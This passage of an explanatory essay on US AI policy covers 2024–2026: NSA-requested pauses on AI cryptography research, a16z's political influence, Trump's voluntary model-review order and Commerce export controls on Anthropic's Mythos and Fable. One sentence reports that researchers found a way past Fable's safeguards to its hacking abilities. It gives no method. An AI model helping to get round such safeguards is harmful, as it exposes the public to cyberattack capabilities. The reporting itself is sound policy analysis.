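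Officials in 2024 could therefore control some privately produced mathematics by attaching secrecy to a research contract, holding up a patent or restricting the export of unpublished technology. If an AI model produced a nuclear weapon design, the law on restricted data might cover it. But officials could not have classified a field of mathematics without a new law from Congress, and that law would have faced the constitutional question that the courts left open in 1979.

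### The 2026 request on cryptography

Late in 2026, under Trump, the government showed that it could sometimes hold back mathematical research without such a law. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

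The companies have not confirmed a pause. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause, but said it was unclear whether all of them did.

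The companies are withholding findings about encryption that people rely on now, but some other work on the subject is public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms, neither of which affected systems in use. The companies also mentioned recent Anthropic papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some newer encryption, in their December statement.

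So far this looks more like the physicists' silence of 1940, or the NSA's voluntary reviews of the 1980s, than like restricted data. It is also easier to arrange when only a few companies have models that can do the work, since an agency can reach them all with a few phone calls. On a podcast that a16z produces, Altman said officials were right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research.

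This makes the remark about mathematics easier to believe, because a national security official could think the government was able to suppress dangerous results even if they hadn't worked out which law would allow it. It isn't evidence about what Biden's officials planned.

The NSA may now want stricter controls. According to Geo News, it is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research themselves. One of the sources said the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and forbid them to read it, much as the Atomic Energy Act does with a physicist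 who designs a bomb at home.

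## How has the claim been used in AI politics?

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) published a political programme, *The Little Tech Agenda*, eleven days before they first discussed the meetings publicly. They named bad government policy as the greatest threat to startups and promised to support or oppose politicians "regardless of party". They argued that dominant companies "wire the government against startup competitors", and that the usual result is a monopoly or cartel enforced by the state. Andreessen's later account of the White House fits that theory closely, with officials offering the protection and large AI companies receiving it.

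### From the campaign to the government

Andreessen told the fuller versions of the story while he was helping Trump prepare to govern, advising on hiring and on technology, business and economic policy. According to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government, he later worked as an "unpaid intern" for Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, and joined the council that advises Trump on science and technology. Two former a16z partners took government jobs. Sriram Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026, and Scott Kupor runs the office that manages the federal workforce.

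Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, three days after Andreessen's interview with Douthat appeared. The founders had wanted this, but Trump had promised to cancel the order in December 2023, five months before their meetings at the White House. The Republican platform repeated the promise, as Fortune (2024) noted. By July 2024, former Trump officials at the America First Policy Institute had drafted a replacement, according to *Trump and his allies woo Silicon Valley with hands-off AI policy*. Andreessen's claim about two or three companies became public only in November 2024, so it may have helped to justify the revocation but cannot have been the origin of the idea. In his own order that January, Trump complained of barriers to innovation and "engineered social agendas" but did not use Andreessen's claim.

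The firm's influence is better documented in the fight over state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI rules that he considered too burdensome. Bloomberg reported that a16z had helped shape the order. One unnamed former White House official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, could veto any proposal on AI, though the events of 2026 suggest that any veto had limits. Andreessen publicly defended the order by saying that a "50-state patchwork is a startup killer". He was again speaking for startups, but this argument didn't depend on his story of the meetings.

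Andreessen gave $25 million and a16z gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry, according to the Revolving Door Project.

### The case against Anthropic

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture months before he used Andreessen's story against it. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay describing AI as a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening politicians into passing rules that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

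Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. According to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, he said AI should be "a matter of policy over politics" and listed the company's work with the administration. His best evidence against the charge was a California safety law that Anthropic had supported. It applies only to developers above a certain financial size, so Amodei could say that it spared startups. This answers the claim that Anthropic wants to stop people founding companies, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that a company would have to start paying for compliance just as it grew large enough to challenge Anthropic.

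Drawing on long experience of corporate spin, Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere but called the company hypocritical for building the technology it warns about. Sincerity doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because a company can believe in a rule and still profit from it.

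The Weiss clip came up during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to sell its models to the Pentagon "for any lawful purpose" because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Two days later, Sacks shared the clip, said it was true and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over".

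In the clip, Andreessen says the officials promised to wrap two or three companies "in a government cocoon", protect them from competition and dictate what they do. The figure of nearly 60 million views comes from MRC Free Speech America, part of a conservative media group. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so far fewer people may have watched the video.

Sacks was right that people had moved. The three former officials Semafor named had all gone to Anthropic by the end of 2025. They were Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the AI Safety Institute at the Commerce Department; Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology at the National Security Council; and Ben Buchanan. No public account places any of them at the May 2024 meetings, though Chhabra and Buchanan worked in the White House at the time and could have been there. Kelly worked at Commerce, and Horowitz referred to the person who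 made the remark about mathematics as "he", which would rule her out.

MRC Free Speech America nonetheless states as fact what Sacks only implied, that "the officials behind that aggressive agenda" now work for Anthropic. The hiring is also weak evidence of a bargain, because officials who worry about the dangers of AI might naturally look for work at the company most vocal about those dangers. People moved between a16z and Trump's White House for similarly ordinary reasons.

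When the post appeared, Anthropic was losing government business because it would not do as the government told it, and the Pentagon soon labelled it a "supply chain risk" for the same reason. This was awkward for the argument, because the officials Andreessen described wanted companies that would obey the government in return for protection. Sacks could reply that Anthropic had been happy to cooperate with Democrats, but then his complaint was more about the company's politics than about cartels.

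Elon Musk, whose AI business competes with Anthropic and has a16z's backing, shared the clip in June 2026. That same month, Daniel Eth suggested that officials at the meetings had only been making a forecast. By then the Trump administration was itself restricting AI models.

### Trump's own controls

Sacks lost his White House post in March 2026. The Week's *AI* lists his departure among three causes of the change in policy, along with new rules in other countries and security officials' alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

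In early May, officials told The New York Times that they were discussing a formal government review of new models, possibly with the NSA among the reviewers. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described this as reviving a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked. Google and Microsoft agreed that month to give the government access to their models for security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

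Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May and had invited technology executives to watch, but he postponed it at the last moment. Kahn (2026) attributes the delay to lobbying by Sacks and by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June, as BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains. BGR is a lobbying firm whose clients include a16z.

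The signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a scheme that developers may join or ignore. It works in three steps:

1. The government builds a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government up to 30 days' access.
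3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, this made his order milder than Biden's, which had required the largest developers to report. Trump's order also selected models by what they can do, whereas Biden's used the amount of computation in training. A startup with a small but dangerous model could therefore be covered, though it would not have to take part.

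The order does not mention open-weight models. When the White House later briefed the leading AI companies on the finished framework, Axios reported that open models would be excluded, according to Techdirt. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so smaller startups were left without the testing criteria that the large companies had heard about in person. Some critics said this would favour the large companies.

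The next measure was compulsory. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards that Anthropic had released widely. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced models.

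Officials acted after another American company reported that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards to its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other companies' public models could do much the same. It said that if the government recalled every company's models on such grounds, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments." But Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures. Sacks's supporters could fairly call that a request for licensing.

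Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the letter startled lawyers. Commerce had for years advised companies that using software over the internet, without receiving the code, was not an export, but the letter treated it as one. Biden's export rule of January 2025 had covered only the weights of closed models and had not applied to people using a chatbot. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, which shows that controls on one large developer also affect the smaller companies that build on its models.

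On 26 June Commerce let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Four days later Commerce relaxed the controls on Anthropic, and the company restored access to Fable worldwide, Fortune (2026) reported.

Trump's officials were more lenient toward open-weight models, at least American ones. In July, Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended distillation as part of open development but accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using it to copy Fable. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the administration was threatening sanctions against Chinese developers while trying to avoid broad limits on open models. The a16z founders had asked for a similar policy.

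### The charge of inconsistency

Mike Masnick had anticipated the contradiction in Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*, published on 5 May 2026. He compared the proposed review with the voluntary testing that Biden's officials had arranged with OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought Trump's plan was stricter and less careful. He noted that Andreessen was still calling Biden's approach "ruinous" on podcasts. After the June controls, he wrote in Techdirt that the founders had said they feared a government that would shut down powerful models and pick winners, and that Trump had now done more of both than Biden ever proposed.

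Executives at frontier companies told Politico that Trump's improvised controls were more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, and that they now wanted formal rules, according to Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*. But these were large developers asking for a predictable system, and Andreessen would probably see their request as the start of the bargain he warned about.

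Dean Ball's criticism carries more weight because he had worked on AI policy for Trump. He argued that the voluntary scheme had in practice become an involuntary licensing system, and a bad one, because the administration did not know what a developer must do to win approval. He predicted that companies would therefore be refused every time they asked to release a powerful model. The Commerce Department relaxed the controls within days, which weakens that prediction but not his complaint about the missing standards. There is also some evidence that the scheme was still voluntary. Meta, where Andreessen is a director, had reportedly declined to let officials vet its models, and it remained free to decline.

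The strength of the inconsistency charge depends on the comparison. The letter to Anthropic was clearly harsher than Biden's published policies, since no Biden official took an American company's model away from American users. But it was much milder than what Andreessen says he heard in private, because Trump's officials did not forbid startups and singled out one company for 18 days. Their actions most resemble his account in the choice of trusted partners, where the government helps decide who gets the best models first. According to a New York Times report that Masnick quotes, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that tighter restrictions would cement Anthropic and OpenAI as market leaders. Andreessen's theory of regulatory capture describes the same outcome, though in this case the president was Trump, whom he endorsed.

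Masnick argues that the founders cared about access all along. He cites the investor Jason Calacanis, who told an interviewer that Silicon Valley turned on Biden because he "didn't return their calls". Calacanis was speaking about business people in general and has no special knowledge of the a16z meetings. He also said that access is valuable because it lets companies shape policy, which makes it hard to treat access and policy as competing motives.

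Andreessen now has access to government. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs* that at the end of June he had a seat on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, and that his firm has billions at stake in decisions the board helps to shape.

His side has a reasonable answer on several points. Sacks had left his post before the controls and lobbied against the May draft, so it is hard to accuse him of dropping his principles when his own party took power. The order Trump eventually signed was voluntary and ruled out licensing, and the framework reportedly left open models alone. A White House official told Axios that the administration had "never wanted" to restrict Anthropic but that its "hands were tied". Masnick treats political dislike of an expert Anthropic had consulted as the real reason, but the Axios passage he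 quotes supports only the weaker claim that the choice of expert made matters worse.

One defence blames the AI companies. Anthropic had introduced Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly, then advertised the safeguards that kept Fable's users from its full abilities. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that a company that calls its product "a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it eventually. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made a related accusation in July, when he told Axios that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". Nvidia sells chips across the AI industry, so it has its own reasons to oppose limits.

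Girnus's argument about why Trump's officials acted also helps defend Biden's. Companies were already warning in 2023 and 2024 that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. If such warnings can lead an administration hostile to regulation to restrict a model within months, they could also have led a Biden official to expect tight control of a few developers, even if that official had no wish to protect those developers from startups.
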